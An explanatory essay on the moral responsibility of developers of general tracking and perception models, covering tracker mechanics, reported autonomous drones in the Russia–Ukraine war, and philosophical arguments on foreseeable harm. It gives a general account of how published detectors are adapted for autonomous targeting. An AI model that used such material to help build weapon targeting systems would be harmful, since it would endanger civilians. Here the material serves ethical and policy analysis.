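# Are developers of general tracking and perception models responsible when their work is turned into weapons?

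## What are general tracking, search and coordination components, and who makes them?

Computer vision is the branch of computing that extracts information from images and video. Much of the work in this field produces reusable parts, such as a model that draws a box around every person in a photograph, a program that follows each box through a video, or a collection of labelled pictures for training either one. Universities and companies often publish these parts for anyone to use. Adžemović (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking*, lists driving, sports analysis, retail, robotics, biology and surveillance among the fields that rely on trackers.

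Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, writes that states and arms manufacturers increasingly look to civilian software and data when they build military systems. If a component written for sports broadcasts ends up guiding a weapon, the weapon's builder is plainly involved. Whether the component's developer shares the responsibility is harder to say and depends a good deal on what the component does and how it spreads to other users.

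A general component is a model, dataset or software library for perception, search or coordination that was not made for one particular product. Weaponization means building such a component into a system that selects, follows or attacks targets, or that directly supports those tasks. A component is dual-use if it has both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. Almost any detector or tracker qualifies, so the label does little to separate worrying components from harmless ones.

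### What each kind of component does

An object detector takes a single image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class, such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold the user sets. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more people but also raises more false alarms.

Segmentation marks which pixels belong to an object instead of drawing a box around it. Many detectors find only the classes in their training pictures, so anyone who wants a new class has to collect and label new pictures. Meta's SAM 3 removes that step for many objects. The user types a short noun phrase, such as "yellow school bus", and the model returns an outline and an identity for every match in an image or short video (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025, *SAM 3*). The user can therefore choose what to look for after the developer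 has finished the model.

Multi-object tracking follows detected objects over time. The usual method runs a detector on every frame and then links the boxes across frames, so that each person keeps the same identity number throughout. The number is an arbitrary label, such as "person 7", and doesn't include a name.

Re-identification matches pictures of the same person across cameras whose views do not overlap. The software turns each picture into a list of numbers, and training pushes the lists for one person close together and those for different people apart. Given a query picture, it ranks stored pictures by how close their lists are to the query's. Asperti, Fiorilla and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification*, call this a crucial task in surveillance, so it looks less innocent than the other components listed here. Trackers also use the technique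 to recognise a person who reappears after stepping behind a tree.

Search planning means deciding where to look first. Mountain rescuers, for example, compare a missing person with records of past cases and mark out the area where someone like them is most likely to be. Multi-agent coordination divides a job among several machines, for example by giving each drone its own strip of hillside. *The Efficiency of Drones Usage for Safety and Rescue Operations* recommends combining more drones with automatic image recognition in searches for missing people, and *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (2026) discusses fleets of ground robots and the difficulties professional searchers have with them.

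### How a tracker links two frames

Suppose a camera films two walkers passing each other on a path. In the first frame, the tracker has given identity A to a woman in a red jacket and identity B to a man in a green one. Every box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, at the same height in the picture. Box A runs horizontally from pixel 100 to 140, and box B from 130 to 170. In the second frame, the detector returns two boxes without identities, box 1 from 110 to 150 and box 2 from 120 to 160. The tracker has to match each of these boxes to A or B.

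The standard way to compare positions is "intersection over union", the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Box A and box 1 share a strip 30 pixels wide, or 3,000 pixels, and together cover 5,000, which gives 0.6. Box A and box 2 share 2,000 pixels out of 6,000, which gives 0.33. For appearance, suppose the software gives the woman's earlier picture a similarity score of 0.2 with box 1 and 0.9 with box 2, and the man's 0.8 with box 1 and 0.3 with box 2.

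The tracker turns each score into a distance by subtracting it from 1 and then adds the two distances with weights. Yang, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking*, give the most common formula:

D = λ × (appearance distance) + (1 − λ) × (position distance)

With λ at 0.5, both count equally:

| Pairing | Overlap | Likeness | Position distance | Appearance distance | Combined distance |
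|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with box 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| A with box 2 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| B with box 1 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| B with box 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The tracker picks the set of pairs with the smallest total. Pairing A with box 2 and B with box 1 gives a total of about 0.82, against 1.15 for the alternative, so the tracker correctly chooses the pairing in which the walkers have crossed. Using position alone, it would have made the opposite choice (0.80 against 1.33) and swapped the two people, an error called an identity switch. In this example, any weight on appearance below about 0.31 causes the swap. Engineers usually set the weight by trying many values on test videos.

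A working tracker also estimates each person's speed and compares new boxes with the predicted position instead of the old one. That helps, but *Does Appearance Help?* (2026) notes that trackers relying on motion alone still do badly in crowds and when people stay hidden for long, so developers added appearance matching.

### What comes out of a search for a missing hiker

In a search for a missing person, rescuers use a planning model to choose where to look, a drone photographs the area, detection software scans the photographs for people, and someone walks to the place it marks. *First Successful Rescue of a Lost Person Using the Human Detection System*, by Niedzielski, Jurecka and colleagues, describes one such search in Poland in June 2021, for a 65-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease who had left his house the day after a stroke. The rescuers used a "bike wheel" model, a small circle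 inside a larger one, which gives priority to roads, paths and streams. Their drone took 782 photographs on four flights. The detection software, SARUAV, found the man in a batch of 121 that took under six minutes to process and check.

SARUAV's output is a map with yellow pins, a list of coordinates and the names of the matching photographs, which an analyst checks by eye. The detector does not have to recognise a person. On Monviso in Italy in 2025, the software singled out a cluster of red pixels that turned out to be a dead climber's helmet, according to ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber*.

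Without the map, the output is a short record of an object of class "person", its position, the time and, if a tracker is running, a match to the same object a moment earlier. A stretcher party, a border patrol or an artillery unit could use that record. The field's vocabulary and training images are not reliable guides to purpose either. *Take Me Home, Wi-Fi Drone* (2026) presents a system that finds lost hikers by their phones' Wi-Fi signals, and describes a device being "locked onto" and a drone that must "rapidly approach the target". SARUAV's training photographs include people in camouflage colours.

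A tool's design sometimes does show its purpose. SARUAV's makers designed its screens with rescuers and recommend flying it in daylight over open country. Brockmann argues that basic algorithms have too many uses to reveal much about intent, but that a dataset increasingly reflects what people want a model to do as they select, label and package the data for a task. Thousands of labelled pictures of one army's vehicles would suggest a military purpose far more strongly than a collection of street photographs would. Evidence of intent therefore tends to build up late in the chain, after developers have finished the general components.

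### From dataset to end user

Venkat and Anjali (2026) document the sources of their components in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*. They started with YOLO11n, a small detector from the company Ultralytics, whose weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) had been trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. They then fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on a smaller dataset to suit their task. For colour imagery they used a modified copy of HERIDAL, a set of aerial photographs from mountain search exercises, that another contributor had posted on Zenodo, a public research repository. In that copy, 66 of the 103 test images were identical to training images.

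A developer is a person or organisation that creates a general component, such as Ultralytics or the people who created COCO and HERIDAL. A publisher makes a component available to others. Zenodo is a publisher, as is the contributor who repackaged HERIDAL, and a journal or the developer itself can also be one. An integrator adapts general components and builds them into a system, as Venkat and Anjali did. If a rescue service adopted their system, it would be the end user, and finding lost people would be the end use. Export law has its own definitions of several of these terms.

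Each participant in the chain can easily trace the components it uses, but can see little of how others use its own work. Integrators know which model and dataset they downloaded, and on what licence. The researchers who made COCO may find a paper that cites it, but they won't see a company that trains on its pictures and publishes nothing. A hosting site can count downloads without learning what the files go into. The rescuer who uses the finished system sees a map with pins and may never have heard of COCO. The integrator is usually the only participant who knows both what the components are and what the finished system is for, though it may lose track of the use once the first customer passes the system on. Public authorities also have trouble following these components. Brockmann notes that transfers of software are much less visible to them than shipments of goods, and that some researchers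 may not realise they are exporters.

A single tracker can also combine the work of many groups. The one that Yang and colleagues assembled at a Korean university builds on six earlier models, datasets and software tools. It began with a published detector, YOLOX, whose starting weights came from the COCO dataset. They trained the detector further on CrowdHuman and WiderPerson, two public collections of pictures of people. Their appearance-matching model came from FastReID, a public library, and its starting weights came from the Market-1501 dataset.

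Developers do not need a laboratory to make these components. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), who give a high school as their affiliation in *AegisBench*, fine-tuned three detectors for aerial search on a single consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory. One of their datasets had changed before it reached them. Their copy held 5,755 images, while the original's documentation counts 1,981 source frames. Any duty on developers would apply to people like them as well as to Meta, which could hand it to a legal department.

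Integrators do more than plug parts together. Turning a published component into a system that works in the field takes data and testing that the original developer never supplied. Venkat and Anjali recount an earlier test in which a detector that had found 84% of the people in the HERIDAL dataset went through 18,759 frames from a real search and produced no useful lead. In their own tests, detectors almost never picked out a person lying still in earth-coloured clothes. On 300 real night-time drone images, Vinaykumar and Kamasani's detectors found 2 of 759 people. The extra work is a reason to put more of the responsibility on integrators, but that reason weakens as general models improve and leave integrators less to do.

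### Hosted services and open-weight models

How a developer releases a model determines how much the developer can learn about its use. Meta lets anyone try SAM 3 on a website it runs, or download the trained weights and run the model without Meta.

In a hosted service, the model stays on the supplier's computers and users send their images to it. The supplier can record who sent what, refuse some requests and close accounts. But a request to find every "person" in a video looks much the same from a film editor as from a militia, and the supplier does not learn what the customer does with the results. The supplier may learn more from patterns over time, such as a steady stream of aerial footage from a war zone.

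An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The supplier cannot see how people use the downloaded copies, withdraw them or correct them, and users can fine-tune them for any purpose. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, give the example of a battlefield assistant demonstrated by Palantir, a software company with many military clients. The assistant ran on an adapted open language model from the research group EleutherAI, and they found no evidence that EleutherAI had designed the model for conflict. They propose that developers hide a watermark in a model's weights so that investigators could trace a misused copy to its source. They acknowledge that this works only if someone gets hold of the system in use, for instance by recovering a drone.

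Hosted services give a supplier the best view of misuse, but they are the least useful arrangement for drones. A search drone's radio link carries only a fraction of one video stream, so designers have good reason to run the detector on board or nearby. Venkat and Anjali describe an earlier rescue drone that ran a small detector on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and sent back only its results. It found 38 of 42 hidden people over 17 field experiments. SARUAV runs on a laptop in the field and sends no images to remote computers.

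Once the weights are public, a developer can hardly monitor what users do, so responsibility has to depend on what the developer could have expected beforehand. An outcome is reasonably foreseeable if a careful person in the developer's position would have expected it as a real possibility, even if the developer never thought about it. Trusilo and Danks compare this to throwing a rock at someone's head, where the thrower cannot escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land. They hold that use in conflict is foreseeable for almost every civilian AI system. That may well be right, but only in a very general sense. Someone who publishes a person detector today can expect that some army will try it, but cannot know which army or for what purpose.

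## Have these components ended up in weapons, and how much did they contribute?

Weapons makers on both sides of the war in Ukraine build on published vision software, and Ukrainian makers have said so in interviews. Linking a specific published model to a specific weapon is much harder. An investigator who takes apart a crashed drone can read a maker's name off a chip, but a trained model is a file in the drone's memory, which may be encrypted or burnt. Investigators therefore know a good deal about the hardware in these drones but very little about the software.

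### Russia's V2U drone

The V2U is a Russian loitering munition, a small drone that flies to an area, searches for a target and dives into it. Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of its parts on 9 June 2025. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the agency on the drone's "ability to autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". The drone used a Chinese Leetop minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin module from the American chip company Nvidia. Robotics firms and hobbyists buy Jetson modules to run vision software on a machine without sending its images elsewhere.

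The agency did not name the model that recognises targets, though it identified the makers of several other parts. It traced the motor to Shanghai Dualsky Models, the light sensor to Sony and a relay to TE Connectivity, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*. It also found only one GPS receiver, and concluded that the Russians had probably given up on satellite navigation because of Ukrainian jamming. The drone presumably navigates by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) presents the drone's abilities as unconfirmed Ukrainian reports and its developer as unclear.

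Early V2Us did not have to choose targets for themselves, because an operator could steer them by video through a mobile-phone modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, found that drones Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems, but those from October and November had none (*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*). The missing modems are good evidence of autonomy, because nobody can steer a drone that has no radio, but they don't show what the software on board could recognise.

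The best-known V2U attack leaves the same question open. On 24 May 2025 the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov, who posts as "Flash", reported that seven V2Us had circled over the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived at cars and people in a market. Calibre Defence notes that a detector can pick out a howitzer fairly easily because little else looks like one, whereas a civilian car carrying soldiers looks like any other car. Its analyst could not tell what the V2U had been trained to attack.

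CSIS writes that the V2U "reportedly" runs a trained copy of YOLOv5, a detector that Ultralytics released in 2020. (Ultralytics also made YOLO11n, which Venkat and Anjali fine-tuned to find people from the air.) The identification may well be right, but it's shaky, because CSIS also describes a system that recognises things by contrast, shape and motion and not by "semantic classification", whereas a YOLO detector assigns a class to each box. The hardware accounts also differ a little, with the intelligence agency listing a Leetop A203 and CSIS an A603. If the V2U did run YOLOv5, its builders could have started from Ultralytics' published weights or trained the network from scratch, which matters a good deal for judging what Ultralytics contributed.

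### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones hit a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. In August the *New York Times* reported that the drone responsible had flown without any human control. The reporters relied on Ukrainian drone experts, officials and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of this drone and similar ones, according to a summary by the Russian exile outlet Meduza (Meduza, *NYT*, 2026).

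The drones were Molniyas, a cheap Russian type. They had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator, and the group of about six sent out no radio signals. Investigators found Jetson Orin modules inside. The module from the attack was unencrypted, so the experts could open the terrain images that the drone steered by. They also examined the module's code, which they said showed the kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack. They think an operator sends the drone to a place such as a petrol station, and the software then picks out a target there, such as a propane tank.

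The evidence about the hardware is strong for this type of drone. Officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two, and the reporters photographed the Nvidia module in each. This partly addresses a gap noted in TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin*, which said that no independent laboratory had confirmed the chip. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the article, so the public has only the officials' word for that drone's hardware. The public also has only their word for the code, and Meduza doesn't give the model's name.

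This gap could probably be closed. Anyone with an unencrypted model file can see how the network's layers connect, which is usually enough to identify the family of detector. Comparing the file's weights with published ones might also show which of them the builders started from.

The Insider reported that Kateryna Bondar, who studies both sides' drones at CSIS, called the strike the first documented case of an autonomous Russian drone killing civilians. By one Ukrainian manufacturer's account, Ukraine may have killed soldiers with autonomous drones earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays the manufacturer's description of a one-off test near Bakhmut two years before, in which ten quadcopters were sent to destroy whatever they found and killed two Russians.

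Nvidia had already faced questions about its modules in 2025, after a Ukrainian official described a Jetson in another Russian drone, the Shahed MS001. According to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson*, Nvidia said the modules are neither available in Russia nor designed for military purposes, and that it would cut off any distributor found violating US export controls. Russia could still have them, since Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) describes the module as unavailable from sellers in Russia but obtainable through resale markets. Nvidia can at least cut off distributors, but Ultralytics has no equivalent step for a file that anyone can download.

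The Jetson cases are part of a much larger pattern. CSIS reviewed a Ukrainian database of more than 5,350 foreign electronic components from Russian weapons and identified 705 drone components that could support AI: 465 processors, 122 memory units and 118 sensors. US-based companies made about 57% of the processors and 69% of the memory. A processor that can run a detector can also handle more routine tasks, and CSIS warns that finding such parts does not prove that a drone was autonomous.

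### What the builders say they use

Interviews provide some of the evidence that the wreckage doesn't. Bondar spoke to dozens of Ukrainian officials and drone makers for CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which covers the war to the end of 2024. She found that Ukrainian engineers increasingly start from open-source tools and existing vision models to save time and money, especially for drones they expect to lose.

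ZIR sells a module the size of a bar of soap that fits many kinds of strike drone. Its recognition software, trained on open-source data, picks out infantry, tanks, trucks and civilian cars, and can lock on to a target from 1 km away. The company uses ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, for flight. This is about as clear a case of weaponization as the public record holds, because the company itself is describing a product it sells. But "open-source data" doesn't identify a dataset, so the training data can't be traced to a particular developer.

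Skydio, an American drone company, is a different case because it was both developer and integrator. Its tracking software began in 2014 as a way for consumer drones to follow athletes, and Skydio later adapted it to detect military targets. About 1,000 of its drones have gone to Ukraine, mostly for reconnaissance, and the company has sent staff there more than 30 times to refine the product.

Researchers also test published detectors for military use before anyone builds a product. *Exploring Neural Network Methods for Software of Military Object Detection*, by Bychkov, Merkulova and colleagues, compares three well-known detectors, Faster R-CNN, SSD and YOLO, on military objects in drone video. This laboratory study at a university in Kyiv did not produce a weapon, but its stated aim was to choose a method for further software.

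The evidence for Russia is less direct. CSIS followed more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, many of them used by volunteer engineers, and its report *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* lists YOLO among the models that Russian developers adapt for military use. This supports a general claim about Russian practice but not a claim about any one supplier, because several unconnected groups have released detectors under the YOLO name.

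An operator of the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, told an interviewer about an aid called "Ira" that takes over in the last stage of an attack. The Lancet's manufacturer, ZALA Aero, sells civilian software called IRRA that detects fires, floods and faults in energy installations. CSIS infers from the similar names that the two are the same software. That's a reasonable guess, but it rests only on one operator's account and the similar names. If it's correct, ZALA again adapted its own product.

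### From research papers to surveillance patents

Weapons builders rarely publish their sources, but patent applicants have to describe their inventions. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) used patents to follow computer vision research. They matched papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020 with every patent that cited them, more than 40,000 documents in all. They counted a patent as a surveillance patent if it contained at least one word from a set of surveillance terms. *Nature* published a later version of the study in 2025.

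The study found more than 11,000 surveillance patents that cite these papers. Between the 1990s and the 2010s, the number of papers with at least one such patent rose more than fivefold. Much of this increase reflects growth in the field. Among papers cited in any patent, the share cited in surveillance patents rose from 50% to 79%, a factor of about 1.6, so the number of patent-cited papers must itself have more than tripled. The 79% excludes papers that no patent cites.

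A patent's citation of a paper shows that the applicant, a lawyer or a patent examiner listed it as earlier work relevant to the invention. The inventor may have built on the paper's method or cited it to show that the new method differs. Many patents never become products, and a citation doesn't establish that anyone ran the paper's code. Classifying patents by keyword can also mislead, because patent lawyers tend to list every use they can think of. A patent for counting shoppers could match because of one line about security monitoring.

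The study also misses some uses. An army that downloads a detector and puts it in a drone doesn't file a patent, and neither does a police force that buys a finished system. The study also measures surveillance, not attack, so it can't provide a figure for weapons.

Kalluri and colleagues also read a smaller sample of 100 papers and 100 patents by hand and recorded what each claimed to do, which is more direct evidence of what developers could have expected. Of the papers, 71% presented the ability to extract data about human bodies or body parts as a strength of the method, compared with 65% of the patents. The paper's headline figure of 90% for all human data is less useful here because it includes pictures of offices and roads. The interest in people was therefore present in the research before it was patented. They argue that this rebuts the defence that a few bad actors misused innocent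 work. Their argument largely holds for surveillance but is weaker for weapons, because a researcher can describe counting pedestrians without describing an attack on them.

### What larger models can do on board

Most of the components in these cases are small models that do one job. General-purpose AI may replace them, using large models like those behind chatbots, which can handle many tasks without separate training for each. In 2026, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, examined whether such models could fly a drone while an enemy jams its communications. Its paper *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* concludes that they can't yet match a human operator. They can make complex decisions that depend on context, but they haven't proved reliable in changing conditions and are too slow for many of a drone's tasks.

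Processing speed matters because a drone keeps moving while its software works. The V2U cruises at 60 km/h, or nearly 17 metres a second. With a detector that handles 30 images a second, it moves about half a metre between images. With a model that took two seconds to process an image, it would fly more than 30 metres before getting a result.

Weight and power are further obstacles, because a more capable model needs a heavier and more expensive chip that drains the battery faster. Running the model on a remote computer avoids this but requires a radio link that can be jammed, which the V2U's builders apparently wanted to avoid. GovAI estimates that it will take at least one to three years before models as capable as today's best fit on board most drones, if current trends hold. The estimate does not cover when such a model would be quick and reliable enough to use.

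The Avengers, a team in Ukraine's defence ministry that analyses drone footage, got better accuracy from several small models, each fitted to a particular kind of footage, than from a single model for all footage. Small models also suit low-cost hardware. CSIS describes a guidance module from the company The Fourth Law that costs $50 to $100, including the camera.

For now, the published detector or tracker remains the relevant component. What happens next depends partly on which developers release their model weights. GovAI notes that the leading American companies keep theirs private, which stops drone makers from fine-tuning the models on military data. It would like those companies to consider doing more for vetted defence firms. Drone makers can fine-tune open-weight models, and GovAI says the best of these are Chinese.

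### Search and coordination software

There is little evidence here. The V2U is again the most interesting case, because six or seven of them can fly together, and when air defences shoot one down the others reportedly scatter and regroup. Some have coloured markings on their wings, which Beskrestnov believes let the drones recognise one another by camera. CSIS finds this plausible but says it cannot be confirmed, and no teardown in these accounts identifies coordination software. There may be little such software to find, because programmers have known since the 1980s that simple rules, such as keeping a set distance and matching a neighbour's heading, make simulated birds flock. A builder could write such rules without using anyone else's library.

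More ambitious systems have mostly been exhibited rather than used. Kronshtadt, a Russian drone company, has promoted software for controlling swarms since 2021. In 2023 it announced a partnership with another manufacturer to develop such software, which CSIS interprets as a sign that Kronshtadt's own attempt had failed. Ukrainian soldiers told CSIS they had seen no such system in combat. By the end of 2024, Ukraine had tried swarming only in small experiments.

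The nearest thing to a documented case for search is ZIR's use of ArduPilot to send a drone into a set zone to find and attack targets. ArduPilot flies the drone between waypoints, and ZIR's own software finds the targets. None of the cases involves the probability models that mountain rescuers use to estimate where a lost walker is.

Civilian software has reached the people who plan attacks, but as finished apps rather than as components. Russian troops adopted AlpineQuest, a navigation app for hikers, to mark targets and artillery positions, plan routes and share coordinates. CSIS reports that a copy containing spyware circulated among them in early 2025. By then some Russian units had Glaz/Groza, a Russian-made system that passes targets from drone operators to gun crews and, in its newer versions, helps plan drone flights.

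### Being in a weapon and making it possible

A teardown can show at most that a weapon contained a component. How much the component contributed depends on what the builders would have done without it, which varies by weapon.

With the ordinary Molniya, an operator picks the target, and the software then follows a moving patch of high contrast until impact, without identifying what it is. Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025 alone, so one of the war's most common forms of machine vision could have done without the detectors that raise concern in this literature. A V2U without a modem, however, must have some kind of recognition on board, or it could only fly to a point fixed before launch.

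Had Ultralytics never released YOLOv5, the V2U's builders would probably have lost some time and used something else. Bychkov and colleagues had three published detectors to compare, and Russia has its own toolkit, Platform-GNS, for training neural networks to detect and track objects. Its makers give it free to Russian defence companies, and it includes a mode that needs no programming. CSIS also describes a version made to recognise ground targets from the air.

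Data looks harder to replace. The Avengers spent years labelling footage of Russian equipment and lend parts of the collection to approved companies. In 2025, Russia's defence ministry began gathering its own drone footage to train models. Armies made these collections themselves, for war, so no civilian developer is responsible for them.

Ukrainian forces told CSIS that autonomous navigation raises the share of strikes that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%, and that one or two drones can then do the work of eight or nine. Some of the people interviewed sell guidance software, so the top of the range deserves some doubt. More importantly, the figures compare drones with guidance to drones without it, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from published components and how much from what the companies added.

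Replaceability is a limited defence. YOLOv5 is easy to replace because so many other groups have published detectors, and each of them could say the same. Platform-GNS also depends on open research, since it trains deep convolutional networks, a method that took decades of that research to develop. The V2U's builders could have managed without any one of these releases, but it is hard to see how a small drone running on a hobbyist's computer would have learned to pick its own targets if none of them had been published.

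## Is a developer morally responsible for a use that was foreseeable but not intended?

Nothing in the public record suggests that anyone at Ultralytics wanted a Russian drone to choose its own targets. The company released YOLOv5 for general use, and if CSIS is right about the V2U, Russian engineers did the rest. Many people would say this clears Ultralytics, because people answer for what they mean to do. Trusilo and Danks disagree. They set aside systems designed for security work and consider only civilian AI, and their argument has four steps:

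1. People are morally responsible for outcomes they could reasonably have foreseen, whether or not they intended them.
2. Developers of civilian AI can reasonably foresee that someone will use their systems in conflict.
3. So these developers bear some responsibility for that use, at least at first sight.
4. They can reduce this responsibility, or even remove it, by making the harm less likely, for instance through testing, watermarks and monitoring.

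They illustrate the limit of step 1 with a hypothetical machine that kills a random person whenever someone takes ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. A person who has never heard of the machine and happens to breathe at that rate causes a death, but nobody could reasonably blame them for it.

Step 2 is very easy to accept because "conflict" here covers not only attacks but also logistics, sifting data from phones, and hostile acts short of war such as disinformation. Trusilo and Danks concede that a full theory would have to define "reasonably", but they think they can do without a definition because some kind of conflict use is so clearly going to happen. But conflict use includes both a person detector that helps medics find wounded soldiers and one that steers a drone into a market. Getting from step 2 to step 3 requires that the developer foresee wrongful use, and that takes more argument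 than they give.

### Blame, liability and a duty to take care

"Responsible" can mean several things, and Trusilo and Danks use "ethically liable", "morally liable" and "morally responsible" almost interchangeably. Blaming a developer means judging that the developer did wrong. Holding a developer liable means making them pay or accept a penalty, which can be fair even without blame. For example, a tiger's owner may owe compensation for a bite even though she locked the cage with care. A duty to take care applies before anyone gets hurt and concerns what the developer should do now.

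The argument works best as a case for a duty of care. Watermarking a model doesn't undo a death, so it is strange to say that a watermark removes responsibility for one. But a developer who took sensible precautions has met that duty and has a good answer to anyone who blames them later. Whether they owe compensation is a separate question.

People can be blamed for failing to foresee a harm only if they had a duty to look for it. In *Outcomes of Scientific Research* (2008), the philosopher John Forge separates responsibility for past actions from responsibility for future ones, and thinks any adequate account needs both. In *Responsible Dual Use* (2013), Forge gives the example of a railway guard who forgets to check that a carriage door is closed. The guard is responsible for any injury that follows, but a passenger who failed to notice the same door is not, because checking doors isn't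 the passenger's job. Anyone who blames a developer for failing to foresee a weapon therefore has to explain why foreseeing it was the developer's job.

Forge argues that scientists have a special role because science affects people profoundly, and that every working scientist should have known this since the Second World War. He therefore rejects what the philosopher J. L. Mackie called the "straight rule", that people are responsible only for what they intend, and holds scientists responsible for what they foresaw and what they should have foreseen. Heather Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, does not rely on a special role. She argues that everyone, including scientists, has a duty not to be reckless or negligent. The difference matters for people who develop trackers, because the two high-school students who wrote *AegisBench* may not count as scientists in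 Forge's sense, but Douglas's duty covers them.

Douglas takes her definitions from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. A reckless person knowingly creates an unreasonable risk, and a negligent person creates one unknowingly but through their own fault. A farmer who burns off brush in a dry summer without thinking of the danger to the neighbours is negligent, while one who recognises the danger and lights the fire anyway is reckless.

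The traditional reply is that scientists are too valuable to burden with such worries. Douglas answers that people don't treat knowledge as more important than everything else, or they would let their children be used for chemical testing. She also contrasts scientists with defence lawyers, who may keep quiet about a client's past crimes because the justice system gives other people the job of exposing them. Science has no such arrangement, and published software has almost none, because public authorities see so little of where it goes.

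Douglas thinks it is easier to settle what scientists should have foreseen than what ordinary people should have, because scientists constantly discuss the implications of their work with one another. The evidence from AI fits her view. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023), in *Thorny Roses*, surveyed researchers who work on language software, and 77% said that dual use was somewhat or very important to their research, though the largest group (31.8%) took no steps to prevent misuse. Only 48 people completed the 2022 survey, and none of the questions were specifically about trackers. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The dilemma of dual-use AI* (2023) similarly describes civilian developers as knowing that their products might have dual uses but not designing with those uses in mind.

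The press has reported on drones in Ukraine for several years, so a developer of person detectors can hardly claim not to know that such models could be used in weapons. The developer is therefore more likely to be accused of recklessness than of negligence. Recklessness requires an unreasonable risk, and whether publishing a tracker creates one depends on the size of the risk and the benefits of publishing.

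### Fifty downloads in a million

Suppose that a million people download a tracker and 50 of them build it into weapons. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. A developer who assumes that a randomly chosen user won't build a weapon will be right 99.995% of the time, but would be unreasonable to expect that nobody will build one. If each download independently has a 1 in 20,000 chance of leading to a weapon, the probability that none of the million does is 0.99995 to the millionth power, or about 2 in 10²².

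| Downloads | Weapon uses expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | practically 100% |

Real downloads aren't independent, because one drone workshop may account for several. But even if the 50 came from only five workshops, the chance of no misuse would be under 1%.

The developer has a duty when releasing a model because misuse by someone is nearly certain. Publishing is one act that reaches a million people, so the developer has to weigh what all of them together will do. Because almost every user is harmless, it would be wrong to treat a downloader as a suspect on odds of 1 in 20,000, or to blame the developer for failing to spot one of the 50 misusers.

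Near certainty of misuse doesn't make the release wrong, however. It comes from the number of downloads, and the benefits grow with that number too. The developer with 1,000 downloads has only a 5% chance of contributing to a weapon, but the expected ratio of weapons to harmless uses is the same as for the developer with a million. Near certainty only removes the excuse that misuse may never happen. Whether the release was wrong still depends on whether the harm is out of proportion to the good, and whether the developer could have reduced the harm with reasonable effort.

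Bartenders, like developers, can foresee harm they don't intend. Suzanne Uniacke points out in *The Doctrine of Double Effect and the Ethics of Dual Use* (2013) that anyone who takes a job in a bar can foresee that, even with due care, they will almost certainly one day serve someone who then drives drunk and may kill. Few people think this makes the job wrong, but most think a bartender should stop serving a customer who is visibly drunk and holding car keys. Uniacke warns that the case differs in structure from a dual-use dilemma. One clear difference is that a bartender can see the customer, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model can't see who uses it.

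A hosted service can see what its users upload, which may give it evidence about a particular user. Suppose it has about a million users, 50 of whom are building weapons. If 20 of those 50 upload hours of footage from a war zone, and so do 100 harmless users, most of them journalists, then anyone who uploads such footage has a 1 in 6 chance of being a weapon builder. That is good reason to ask questions. A cruder check that caught 90% of the weapon builders but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would stop 45 builders and about 10,000 harmless users. So a supplier's duty towards a particular user depends on having evidence about that user, and export controls also give such evidence great weight.

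### The hammer maker

Trusilo and Danks consider the objection that nobody blames a hammer manufacturer when a buyer hits someone with a hammer. They reply that AI is unlike earlier dual-use technology because it multiplies the power of other technologies. An aircraft engine can power a missile, but AI can help design the missile, choose its target and coordinate it with others.

That reply shows that the stakes are high, but not that the developer is more closely connected to the harm. Electricity and computers also improved nearly every other technology, and few people hold power companies responsible for what their customers make. If anything, the more general a component is, the less its developer knows about any one use.

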